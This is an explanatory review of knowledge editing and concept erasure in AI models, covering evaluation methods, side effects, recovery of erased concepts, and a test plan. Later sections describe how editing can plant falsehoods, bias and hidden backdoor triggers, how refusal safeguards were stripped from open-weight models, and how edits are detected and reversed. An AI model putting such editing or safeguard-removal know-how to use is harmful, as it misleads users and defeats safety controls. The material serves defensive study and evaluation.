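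The group should also check that its success measure captures the right change. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), in which an AI agent edits a small language model's weights, compares the agent's edits with random edits of the same size. It separately checks whether an edit changed the solution to a problem or only the notation of the answer.

To compare the chosen location fairly with random ones, researchers should optimize the edit separately at each location, including the learning rate, and spend the same effort on each. If the chosen location works better than random ones with a simple edit but not with an optimized one, it may still be a convenient place to steer the model, but researchers can't claim that the model's behaviour depends on that location in particular.

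Neither control can establish where the unedited model stores its knowledge, because both measure what happens after a change. To investigate that, the group can test its localization method on planted knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues have released their models, the planted data and the list of weights that hold it, so other groups don't have to train their own models.

Researchers who plant knowledge in a model have to set aside enough weights to hold it. Boglioni and colleagues found that 1% or 2% of the weights was too little for their models to memorise the data reliably, but 5% was enough. In early tests, planting the data in whole attention heads and MLP neurons worked about as well as scattering it across single weights. Using whole components would also be a fairer test of methods that edit them. But a method that finds planted knowledge might still fail on an ordinary model, because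 ordinary training lets every weight learn from every text and may spread a fact much more widely.

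## Testing for side effects and for the return of what was removed

A model can answer correctly right after an edit and still be worse than before. The edit may have damaged something nobody checked, or further training may undo it. Standard editing scores reveal little of this because they are based on questions close to the edited fact, asked soon after the edit.

### Consequences that fail to follow

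Suppose a model has learned that Maria works for a firm in Boston, and someone edits her employer to a firm in Chicago. The edited model may name the new firm, place that firm in Chicago, and still answer "Boston" when asked which city Maria works in. This could happen if the model stored her employer and her city as separate facts. ROME calculates a change for one statement and is designed to leave everything else unchanged, so nothing in the calculation updates the city. Rewording the question about her employer wouldn't reveal the problem.

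It is often unclear what should follow from an edit. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, give the example of changing the winner of basketball's 1998 most valuable player award from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. Should the model now also place Miller on Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls? There's no right answer, so a failure to do so proves nothing. A fair test has to use consequences that follow from the new fact and other facts that stay fixed. (Even Maria's city only qualifies if the firm has one office and she works in it.)

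Nishi and colleagues built an artificial world in which the consequences of each fact are beyond dispute. It has 2,048 entities arranged in three rings, each in a different random order. The facts state which entity is one to four steps from another, clockwise or anticlockwise. If B is one step clockwise from A, and C is one step clockwise from B, then A must be one step anticlockwise from B, and C must be two steps clockwise from A. They trained a small two-layer transformer on random paths through this world. For some pairs of opposite relations, they left direct statements of one direction out of the training data, so the model could get those facts right only by inferring them.

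After training, the model's activations for the entities formed rings like those in the data. Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change single facts. The edits also distorted the activations for entities they hadn't edited, sometimes destroying the ring. The model got worse at recall and inference. The distortion was greater when the new answer was further around the ring from the old one. They call this distortion "representation shattering", and found something similar when they edited facts about the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

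This is a plausible explanation for why changing one fact can hurt a model's reasoning about others. But a two-layer network trained only on rings may be unusually easy to break, and Nishi and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis for larger models. If it holds there, testers should include some large changes to facts, since testing only small ones would make an editor look safer than it is.

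### Test scores that are too high

Even the score for the edited question can be misleading. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) scored edits with the usual editing test and with an evaluation closer to real use. The table shows the percentage success on the edited question for Llama 2 7B, with the usual test first. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEND calculates the weight changes using a second network trained in advance.

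| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 → 56.2 | 100.0 → 86.7 | 100.0 → 61.1 |
| MEND | 96.7 → 28.8 | 99.7 → 47.8 | 94.2 → 33.3 |
| ROME | 96.4 → 74.1 | 99.6 → 83.6 | 95.5 → 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 95.0 → 68.5 | 99.7 → 79.7 | 92.9 → 55.2 |

Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so accumulated damage can't explain the drops. The two scores joined by each arrow use the same editor, model and questions, so the scoring method must be the cause. The size of the drop depends on the question set. ROME loses 16 points on CounterFact and 37 on QAEdit.

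The usual test can also rank editing methods wrongly. On zsRE, fine-tuning comes first with a perfect score, but in the more realistic evaluation it falls well below ROME and MEMIT. Scores on reworded questions also fell, with ROME's dropping from 74.4% to 41.1% on QAEdit.

### Decline under many edits

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how a series of edits affects a model's general abilities. They made CounterFact edits one after another and tested the models on general knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning.

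Llama 2 7B scored 45.9% on MMLU before any edits. With ROME, it scored 44.2% after 20 edits, 27.0% after 50 and 0.1% after 100. Guessing scores 25%, so a score near zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. Li and colleagues call this the "muting effect" because badly damaged models responded to everything with empty or random text. Before that point, the damage can be harder to spot. After 50 ROME edits, the model answered a school maths problem in fluent English but gave the result as 9 instead of 366.

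Other editors lasted longer. A model edited with MEMIT still scored 44.3% after 100 edits, but zero after 500. PMET, a related method, barely lowered Llama 2's score after 1,000 edits, yet reduced Mistral 7B's to zero after 20. So developers can't assume an editor that is safe on one model will be safe on another.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models resist damage better, but their results for ROME on the Pythia models don't show this. After ten edits, the model with 1 billion weights still scored 25.5% on MMLU, while the one with 12 billion fell from 26.2% to 2.6%.

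They concluded that, overall, most editors were only suitable for a few dozen edits. That was fair in 2024, but later editors are considerably better. Liu and colleagues, whose sequential method gives the same result as making all the edits in one large batch, also tested Qwen3 8B's general abilities while making 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time. Its MMLU score fell from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. Its scores for judging sentiment, grammar and whether one sentence follows from another changed by at most 3 points over the same range.

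Liu and colleagues explain the difference between editors by how far the weights can drift. If an editor ignores earlier edits, each new edit can add a change of similar size, so the upper limit on the drift grows in proportion to the number of edits. Editors like AlphaEdit also protect the keys of earlier edits. As these keys accumulate, each new change has to be smaller, and the limit on the t-th change shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The total drift is then at most proportional to

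1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t

which grows roughly like the logarithm of t. After 10,000 edits, this limit is only about 10 times what it was after one edit, compared with 10,000 times for an editor that ignores its history. For the batch-equivalent method, the limit doesn't grow at all. These limits assume that the keys and the gaps in their answers stay below a fixed size, which stops being true when a model is close to collapse. In the experiments, the weights grew in roughly the order the theory predicts, and the models' general abilities declined as they did.

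General benchmarks can still miss many unintended changes. The Qwen3 model that scored 70.5% on MMLU kept its original output on fewer than one in ten of CounterFact's unrelated prompts. A multiple-choice exam shows that the model hasn't collapsed, but it gives little indication of how many other answers have changed.

### What happened to safety

Li and colleagues also reported that a few dozen edits weakened the models' safety. They measured this with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which tests whether it can recognise hateful text. The changes after 20 edits were mostly small. After 50 ROME edits, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B fell from 39.2% to 26.4% on TruthfulQA, but its MMLU score also fell by 12 points, so it may have become worse at answering questions in general.

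The results for MEMIT on Llama 2's chat version provide better evidence. After 100 edits, the model's TruthfulQA score dropped from 30.2% to 24.7%, while its MMLU score hardly changed. This looks like a more specific loss, and a developer who only checked general abilities would have missed it.

Some safety scores rose again after 100 edits. Li and colleagues suspect that this happened because the edits had badly disrupted the models, and the results support this explanation. After 100 ROME edits, the base version of Mistral 7B scored zero on MMLU but 56.7% on ToxiGen, up from 42.5%, so a model can seem safer after edits have broken it. Many of the most heavily damaged models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67% on ToxiGen. These two scores add up to 100%, as they would if each model gave the same answer to every question.

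Neither benchmark measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is what many people mean by safety. The four general tests that Liu and colleagues used don't measure refusal either, so their results over 10,000 edits don't show whether newer editors have solved this problem.

### Erasing knowledge and blocking the path to it

When a developer removes something from a model on purpose, the main risk is that it comes back. An image generator that no longer draws a church when asked may have lost the ability to draw one, or it may still have the ability but no longer connect it to the word "church". Developers can't tell which from ordinary prompts, because the model draws something else in both cases.

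*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes destruction-based removal, which removes the concept from the model, from guidance-based avoidance, which only blocks the path to it. If a method only blocks one path, others should still reach the concept. The researchers tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The team included Gandikota and Bau, who had helped create ESD and UCE, so it was partly testing its own work.

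The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. "Searched input" means that a program searched for an input that would bring the concept back. "Unfinished picture" means that the erased model completed a picture the original model had started. "Extra noise" means that the researchers added randomness while the model was drawing. The last column shows how often the model still drew unrelated concepts correctly. ESD-x changes only the layers that read the prompt, while ESD-u changes the image network more broadly.

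| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Unfinished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

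All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts but differ clearly on the other tests. UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD mostly block the path to the concept, while gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, comes closest to removing it. But the methods that best resist recovery of the concept also do the most damage to unrelated concepts.

No single test was enough. The input search failed on the Task Vector model, but the model recognisably completed Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when the researchers gave it part of the painting. STEREO's recovery rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model had generated more of the picture. In some cases, extra noise brought back a church after the input searches had failed.

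The tests also measure different kinds of risk. The "unfinished picture" column is mainly useful for diagnosis, because anyone who can start a picture with the original model doesn't need the erased one. Searching for an input that brings back what was removed is closer to something a user might do.

### Return after further training

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) took models from which ESD or UCE had removed concepts and trained them further on those concepts. Across ten kinds of object, the original model drew the object recognisably in 74.9% of pictures. ESD lowered this to 0.5%, and the further training raised it to 76.7% or 47.0%, depending on the training method. UCE lowered it to 11.2%, and the same two methods raised it to 48.8% and 58.3%. (The 48.8% is the average of the ten results in the paper's table, but the paper's text gives 59.0%.) They timed the training for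 one object at less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the models had kept the concepts in a suppressed form. The speed of relearning suggests this, but the experiment doesn't prove it. One of their training methods, DreamBooth, is designed to teach a generator new subjects from a few pictures, so it might also have worked on a model that had never learned the concept. After erasure with UCE and retraining with DreamBooth, the model drew chain saws correctly in 98.5% of pictures, compared with 77.3% before the erasure, so at least some of this was new learning. To separate recovery from new learning, researchers would have to give the same training to a model that never knew the concept and compare how quickly the two models learned it. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a released model will stay safe, since the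 concept comes back either way.

Training on something unrelated is a cleaner test, because the new data can't teach the concept. In *Erased but Recoverable*, researchers erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then used DreamBooth to train the model briefly on four pictures of a dog, as a user might to get pictures of a pet. The table shows the percentage of ordinary prompts that produced the erased concept before and after this training.

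| Method | Gun | Nudity | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 → 24 | 44 → 50 | 2 → 8 |
| UCE | 8 → 10 | 28 → 54 | 2 → 2 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26 → 30 | 52 → 83 | 32 → 40 |
| SPM | 22 → 24 | 44 → 58 | 42 → 50 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 → 14 | 2 → 30 | 2 → 8 |
| ResAlign | 4 → 8 | 12 → 14 | 8 → 10 |
| SHACE | 0 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 0 → 4 |

Most of these increases are much smaller than the ones Liu and Zhang found, as one would expect when nobody is trying to bring the concept back. But a good score before the training didn't guarantee a good one after it. Co-Erasing started level with the best method on nudity and ended at 30%. With prompts designed to get around the erasure, its rate rose from 12% to 77%. (The nudity detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies, so these aren't rates of explicit pictures.)

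The result also depended on the kind of training. For guns, ESD's figure rose to 24% after DreamBooth but only to 6% after LoRA, which trains a small add-on. A developer who tested only with LoRA would have seen almost no problem.

SHACE, the researchers' own method, finds the 30 attention heads that change least during fine-tuning on unrelated subjects and leaves them unchanged during erasure. The researchers reason that later training tends to preserve and reuse these heads, so an erasure that depends on changing them is fragile. When they protected no heads, the rate for guns rose from 0% to 34% after the dog training, so protecting some heads helps.

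It is less clear that the choice of heads matters. Protecting either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones gave a rate of 4% after the dog training, compared with 6% for SHACE. SHACE resisted specially designed prompts better, with a rate of 16% compared with 42% and 38% for the other two, but most of that gap existed before the dog training. This resembles the localization experiments in which random components did as well as carefully chosen ones.

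The researchers acknowledge that neither SHACE nor existing methods of this kind can guarantee that a concept will stay erased if someone deliberately retrains the model on it.

### How much returns in language models

In language models, how easily removed knowledge returns depends heavily on how the developer removed it. After unlearning with CUT, a little further training restores the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the dangerous text out of the training data, and their models withstood far more training aimed at teaching it to them.

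In Guo and colleagues' retraining test on athletes, the retraining data didn't contain the tested answers, so the model couldn't relearn them from that data. Up to 63% of the answers still came back, depending on which components the researchers had edited. In LACUNA's similar test on personal data, the amount that came back also varied with the method and the type of data.

But these experiments used closely related material, and the tests on filtered models were deliberately hostile. None gives a rate for harmless training on an unrelated subject, like the dog pictures. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that such training can bring back behaviour a model had learned to suppress, so developers shouldn't assume the rate is zero and should measure it on their own models, using the kind of data their users are likely to train on.

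### A test plan for an edited model

The plan below works for a changed fact or a removed concept. For a removal, the model passes the target test if it doesn't produce the concept.

| Test | What to do | What a good result shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Ask the edited question and score the answer the model actually writes | The edit works for this question | That the model uses the new fact elsewhere, or has lost the old one |
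| Paraphrases | Reword the question and change its format, for instance to multiple choice | The edit isn't tied to one wording | That the consequences follow |
| Consequences | Ask questions whose answers follow from the new fact and unchanged ones | The model can combine the new fact with these others | That it will do so for consequences nobody tested |
| Unrelated abilities | Run general benchmarks, and compare answers on neighbouring and unrelated subjects | The edit caused no broad decline | That there are no narrow losses |
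| Safety behaviour | Check that the model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones | The safeguards still work on these requests | That they would withstand a determined attacker |
| Persistence | Fine-tune copies on several harmless datasets, using more than one method, then repeat the other tests | The edit survives this kind of ordinary use | That it would survive training aimed at reversing it |

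Every test needs the unedited model for comparison. If that model can't work out which city a person works in from their employer and the employer's location, the edited one will fail the consequences test for reasons unrelated to the edit. The persistence test also needs an unedited copy that has had the same fine-tuning, because harmless training can weaken a model's abilities or safeguards by itself.

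The tests should also match how the developer will use the editor. If they plan to make 1,000 edits over a year, they should make 1,000 edits in sequence and test along the way, since a model can seem to work after 20 edits and be useless after 100. They should also read some of the answers, because a model that outputs nothing will never produce a forbidden fact or agree to a harmful request, and so can pass several of these tests.

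A small test can't show that a removed concept never returns. If the concept appears in none of 50 pictures, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 pictures without the concept.

Even a perfect result on all six tests wouldn't show that the knowledge is gone. To show that, the developer would need to have people try seriously to recover it, and to compare the results with those from a model that never learned it. If the edited model relearns the knowledge much faster than the other model learns it, the edit probably left some of it in place.

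## Judging how an editing method could be misused

An ideal edit changes one fact and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This is useful both to a developer correcting an error and to someone planting a falsehood they hope nobody notices. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that this makes knowledge editing a serious safety risk that most people have overlooked.

They argue that editing methods are easy to get, need little computing power, work well and are hard to notice, and that model-sharing websites don't check what uploaders have done to their models. They imagine someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to summarise news, edits in a few political falsehoods, then uploads it and truthfully advertises the improvement. A user who came across one of the falsehoods would probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake.

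### Falsehoods, bias and hidden triggers

The simplest way to cause harm is to plant a false claim in a model. In 2024 experiments that Youssef and colleagues describe, Canyu Chen and colleagues edited models to accept false claims, such as that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19. Everyday claims like this were easier to plant than specialised ones. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with *EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark of malicious knowledge edits. In another experiment, false claims spread from edited models to unedited ones when they exchanged messages.

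An edit can also make a model more biased. When Chen's team planted a single gender-biased sentence in Llama 3, the model's answers became more biased in most of the other categories they measured, which included race and religion. A tester who found and removed only the sentence about gender might greatly underestimate the problem.

The third kind of harm is a hidden trigger, or backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains certain words. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a model that decides on loans for a bank and always approves applicants who know the trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch this, since the tester would have to guess the words.

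These are all laboratory results. Youssef and colleagues rate the likelihood of an attack as high for every group they consider, from the companies that build models to people who only read a model's output. This rating is their own judgment and isn't based on a count of real incidents.

### Do the premises hold?

The first two premises are well supported. Public software libraries offer many editing methods with worked examples, and Mao and colleagues ran their whole benchmark using one of these libraries. Youssef and colleagues report that changing ten facts in a model with 7 billion weights takes almost three minutes with MEMIT, and under seven seconds with MEND once someone has trained its helper network.

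Whether editing works depends on what the attacker wants. The table shows Mao and colleagues' results, in percent, for falsehoods planted with ROME. The last column shows how often the model gave the answer that follows from the planted falsehoods, before and after the edit, on a separate set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Gives the planted answer | Gives it on related questions | Keeps its unrelated answers | Multi-step questions |
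|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.1 | 58.4 | 41.7 | 15.6 → 21.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 53.9 | 50.3 | 21.5 → 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4 | 56.0 | 41.5 | 16.7 → 18.3 |

An attacker can reliably use weight editing to make a model repeat a falsehood, but the falsehood rarely carries over into the model's reasoning. The method is therefore better suited to planting a single false claim than to corrupting a model's advice on a whole subject. Falsehoods that resemble real updates, such as a change of head of state, carried over into multi-step answers more often.

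Mao and colleagues also report high success rates on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, but in those tests they put the false statements in the prompt. The results don't show that an outsider can edit a closed model's weights.

The evidence suggests that malicious edits are hard to notice from benchmark scores but easier to notice by comparing individual answers. After ROME had planted falsehoods in Llama 3 8B, the model's score on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 62.2% to 61.1%, and its score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 85.2% to 83.9%. Mao and colleagues conclude that malicious edits are stealthy, but in their own results ROME changed about half or more of the answers to unrelated questions. Anyone who asked the original model the same questions would see the differences, though these wouldn't prove malice, because benign fine-tuning changes answers too.

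Editing used to be detectable from the damage it did to the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured this damage with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. Single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and to over a million in extreme cases. In Llama 3.2 3B, a newer model, perplexity rose only from 9.46 to 9.59.

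### Finding and undoing an edit

A defender who has both the original and the altered weights can subtract one from the other. If only one matrix has changed, and the change has the rank-one form that ROME produces, the cause is fairly obvious. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case where the defender has only the altered model.

First they tried to find out what the edit had planted. They made 600 known edits to a model, each changing one fact. Then they inserted the edited matrices one at a time and trained other weights in the model to output the answer each one had planted. On new edits, the trained model output the planted answer between 91% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. It did almost as well on kinds of facts absent from its training set. A defender who recovers an answer like "Paris" still doesn't know which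 landmark someone has moved there, but has considerably fewer facts to check.

To undo an edit, they used the fact that any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, which one can sort by size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here σ₁ is the largest size, and the u's and v's are directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original matrix has pieces of size 3, 2 and 1, and that an edit adds a piece of size 10 in a direction of its own. Deleting the largest piece then removes only the edit. If the edit had size 2.5, it would rank second, and deleting the top two pieces would also remove the original's piece of size 3.

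In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in nearly the same direction as the edit, while in Llama 3 the edit was spread over several of the largest pieces. Deleting up to 15 pieces restored the original answer for 94.5% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. In Qwen2.5, the planted answer also remained about a quarter of the time. Llama 3 did as well on six general tests after the reversal as before it.

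Holmov and colleagues found that setting the same weights to zero can undo many different edits. They used 3,000 known edits to learn which weights in the edited layer to zero out, then tested the same selection on new edits. The model again ranked the original answer above the planted one in 68% to 82% of cases for ROME and 70% to 78% for MEMIT. In those cases, the edits must have suppressed the original facts rather than erased them. A developer therefore can't rely on these methods to overwrite a fact, but a defender could use the same approach to undo malicious edits.

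People can also use such a pattern to undo useful corrections. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a way to remove chosen edits and keep the others, once a detector has flagged the harmful ones.

Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that weight edits are hard to reverse without the original model, but these results contradict that, and they tested reversal only on falsehoods in prompts. Their objection to detectors is stronger, because a detector needs training on examples of a particular editing method and does badly on methods it hasn't seen. An attacker could therefore switch to a new method. Youssef and Christin Seifert co-wrote the original warning and the two main papers on reversal, so a test by an unconnected group would be useful.

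Many people fine-tune a model after downloading it, which might remove a malicious edit by accident. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 combinations of models, editors and training methods. After full fine-tuning on reasoning questions, GPT-J still gave 98.0% of the answers that MEMIT had inserted, down from 99.1%, while Llama 2 fell from 86.0% to 22.7%. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) found that edited facts fade more readily than facts from the original training. Still, neither an attacker nor a defender can be sure whether an edit will survive. Youssef and colleagues cite one paper reporting that hidden triggers survive fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues removed edits more reliably by training only the edited layers, which requires knowing which layers those are.

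### Checking where a model came from

The premise about model-sharing sites still seemed to hold in 2026. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which lists provenance and integrity checks among the unsolved problems. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) studied people who publish and download models there and found that nobody ensures that information about a model's origins is complete. Many models have gone through several rounds of fine-tuning, merging or compression, and 36% of the publishers cited intermediate changes that can no longer be traced.

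The main tool for this is the digital signature. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software that lets a publisher sign a model of any size and a downloader check the signature. Google (2025) said it planned to build signing into the upload process of model-sharing sites.

A signature stops a stranger from passing off an altered file as the original developer's. But it only shows who signed the file, so someone who plants a falsehood can still validly sign the result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem for quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. Usually someone other than the developer does this, and no signature links the two versions. The paper recommends that whoever converts the model also sign a list of the exact inputs and settings, so anyone can repeat the conversion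 and compare the results.

Repeating a training run takes much more computing than repeating a conversion. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for proving how someone trained a model, but say these currently require too much computing for large models. Other methods infer from the weights whether two models are related. Comparing one pair takes little computing, but mapping the relationships between all the models on a site would take millions of comparisons. Even then, learning that a model descends from Llama doesn't reveal what its publisher did to it.

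### What does editing add for an attacker?

Attackers had other methods before knowledge editing. The marginal risk of publishing an editing method is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing methods allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same idea to whole models. A model that only reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere adds little risk. The framework also notes that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically.

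As an invented example, suppose 100 people each try to plant a falsehood in a model. With fine-tuning, 90 succeed and testers catch 60 of the altered models, so 30 reach users. With an editing method, 95 succeed and testers catch 25, so 70 reach users. The editing method therefore puts 40 more harmful models in front of users, 5 because more people succeed and 35 because testers catch fewer. If testers then learn to recognise the edits and catch 70, only 25 reach users, and attackers would do better with fine-tuning.

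Here is how the two methods compare for planting a single fact:

| | Fine-tuning | Knowledge editing |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Public libraries, but some experience with training helps | Public libraries with examples to adapt |
| Cost | Sometimes minutes and tens of dollars, sometimes far more | Seconds to minutes of computing |
| Data | Often hundreds of examples, though one statement can be enough | One statement |
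| Detectability | Often disturbs neighbouring facts more, but no single matrix gives it away | Often disturbs them less, but can leave a recognisable mark in one matrix |

At least for a single fact, Youssef and colleagues overstate how much more data fine-tuning needs than editing when they say it requires hundreds or thousands of examples. In Meng and colleagues' 2022 tests, plain fine-tuning on one statement always worked but disturbed neighbouring facts much more than ROME did, so editing's main advantage is greater precision.

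Precision matters only if somebody checks those facts, and the usual benchmarks don't cover them. When Mao and colleagues planted falsehoods by fine-tuning, Llama 3 scored 62.6% and 85.0% on the two tests above, even closer to the unedited model's scores than with ROME. For an attacker who wants to plant one falsehood and faces only benchmark checks, editing seems to offer little over fine-tuning except convenience. It may offer more to an attacker who wants to plant a hidden trigger. Youssef and colleagues report that earlier attacks of this kind required fine-tuning on poisoned data, which is expensive for large models, and that editing reduced both the data and the computing needed.

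In the clearest case of misuse, developers soon turned a 2024 interpretability finding about how models refuse requests into public tools that weaken refusals in open-weight models. Results on the largest models are uncertain, and the process often makes a model worse at other things. Even so, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed in July 2026. Their publishers advertise the change, so it isn't hard to detect. Fine-tuning could already weaken refusals, so the added risk comes from making this easier, and the number of models suggests that ease matters.

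*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a rare example of measuring marginal risk, OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025. On questions about hands-on biological work, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models already available from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. This suggests a small marginal risk, though OpenAI concluded that the release could still add some new capability. A comparison made at release can also become outdated, because users may later fine-tune the model or give it new tools.

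### When the weights are public

Ideally, a developer would release a model that resists harmful changes. Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of such protections often claim resistance to thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but that in tests by other teams the best have held out for only several hundred training steps. Even a model that resists thousands of steps may cost an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars. They also reviewed the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only the one for gpt-oss reported a tampering test. (Some developers may have done this work without reporting it.)

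Youssef and colleagues suggest training models that stop working properly if anyone edits them without a private key, though they acknowledge this may be hard. In a related result, Holmov and colleagues reduced the success rate of edits from 98% to 38% by applying their pattern of deletions during editing. But they did this to test an explanation of how edits work, and an attacker who holds the weights could remove the pattern or use a different method.

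Nobody can recall released weights, so publishing a corrected version doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded or the models they have built from them. New attacks also work on old releases. A developer who published a model before the 2024 result on refusals could not have tested against it, and can't now add a defence to the copies already downloaded. The risk assessment for an open release therefore has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet.

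Public weights also help defenders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that open release lets more researchers test a model for vulnerabilities and work on improvements. The methods for tracing and reversing edits all need access to the weights, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model. Youssef and colleagues consider it possible that an employee could plant a falsehood in a closed model, and its users would then have to rely on the company to find it.

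## The arguments for and against publishing

Defenders need to know how model editing works to trace or reverse an edit, and attackers need the same knowledge to make one. Researchers who learn something about a model's internals therefore have to decide whether to publish it. AI safety researchers have argued about this since at least 2022, mostly on online forums, and people on both sides often confuse two separate worries.

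### Misuse and faster progress

One worry about publishing is misuse, as when people used a finding about how models refuse requests to build tools that remove refusals. The other is that publishing speeds up AI capabilities (what models can do), even if nobody intends harm. A company could use published findings to build a stronger model a few months sooner, leaving less time for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want.

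| | Misuse | Faster capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | Someone who intends it | Ordinary developers |
| Who gains most from a publication | People who can apply a method but couldn't have invented it | Teams that can train large models |
| What a defence would look like | Detecting, blocking or reversing the misuse | Slower development, or faster safety research |

A finding can make existing models easier to misuse without doing much to help people build more capable ones, or the reverse. For example, knowing which direction in a model's activations produces refusals makes it easier to remove the model's safeguards, but is little help in designing a stronger model. Knowing how a model copies a pattern from earlier in its prompt helped one team design a new kind of network, but it wouldn't help someone produce propaganda.

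Most of the argument over publishing interpretability research has been about its effect on AI capabilities. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) analysed the risk of misuse from publishing AI research in general and deliberately left other harms aside.

### The argument for restraint

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known case for caution in a 2023 post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Soares supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) quotes his prediction that a field successful enough to matter will start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us".

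The argument against publishing has three premises: understanding models helps people make them more capable as well as safer, far more people work on making them more capable than safer, and publication can't be undone. The first premise is the most disputed.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and LawrenceC (2023) describe three ways in which mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms, could lead to stronger models. Trying to make a network more interpretable could also make it more capable, though they knew of no case where this had happened. A finding could give someone the idea for a better design. Interpretability tools could also speed up ordinary development, for example by showing quickly whether fine-tuning has taught a model a particular concept. Goodfire now sells a tool of this last kind, Silico,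 which helps customers find out why a model fails.

### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

The standard example of a finding that led to a design is H3, a type of layer that Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead process the text in order and update a running summary. This takes less computation on long texts, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse than attention at language.

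Fu and colleagues looked for the reason using two puzzles from research on how attention works. The first tests whether a model can find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads, and Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had argued that most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt comes from them. The second puzzle, associative recall, gives the model a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and the model has to answer "2".

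Small attention models solved both puzzles perfectly. Two existing state space models, S4D and GSS, got 35.6% and 6.8% on the first, and 86.0% and 78.0% on the second, where guessing scores 25%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities: remembering what came right after a particular token, and comparing tokens that are far apart. They designed H3 to have both. Leaving out some detail, its output is

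Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

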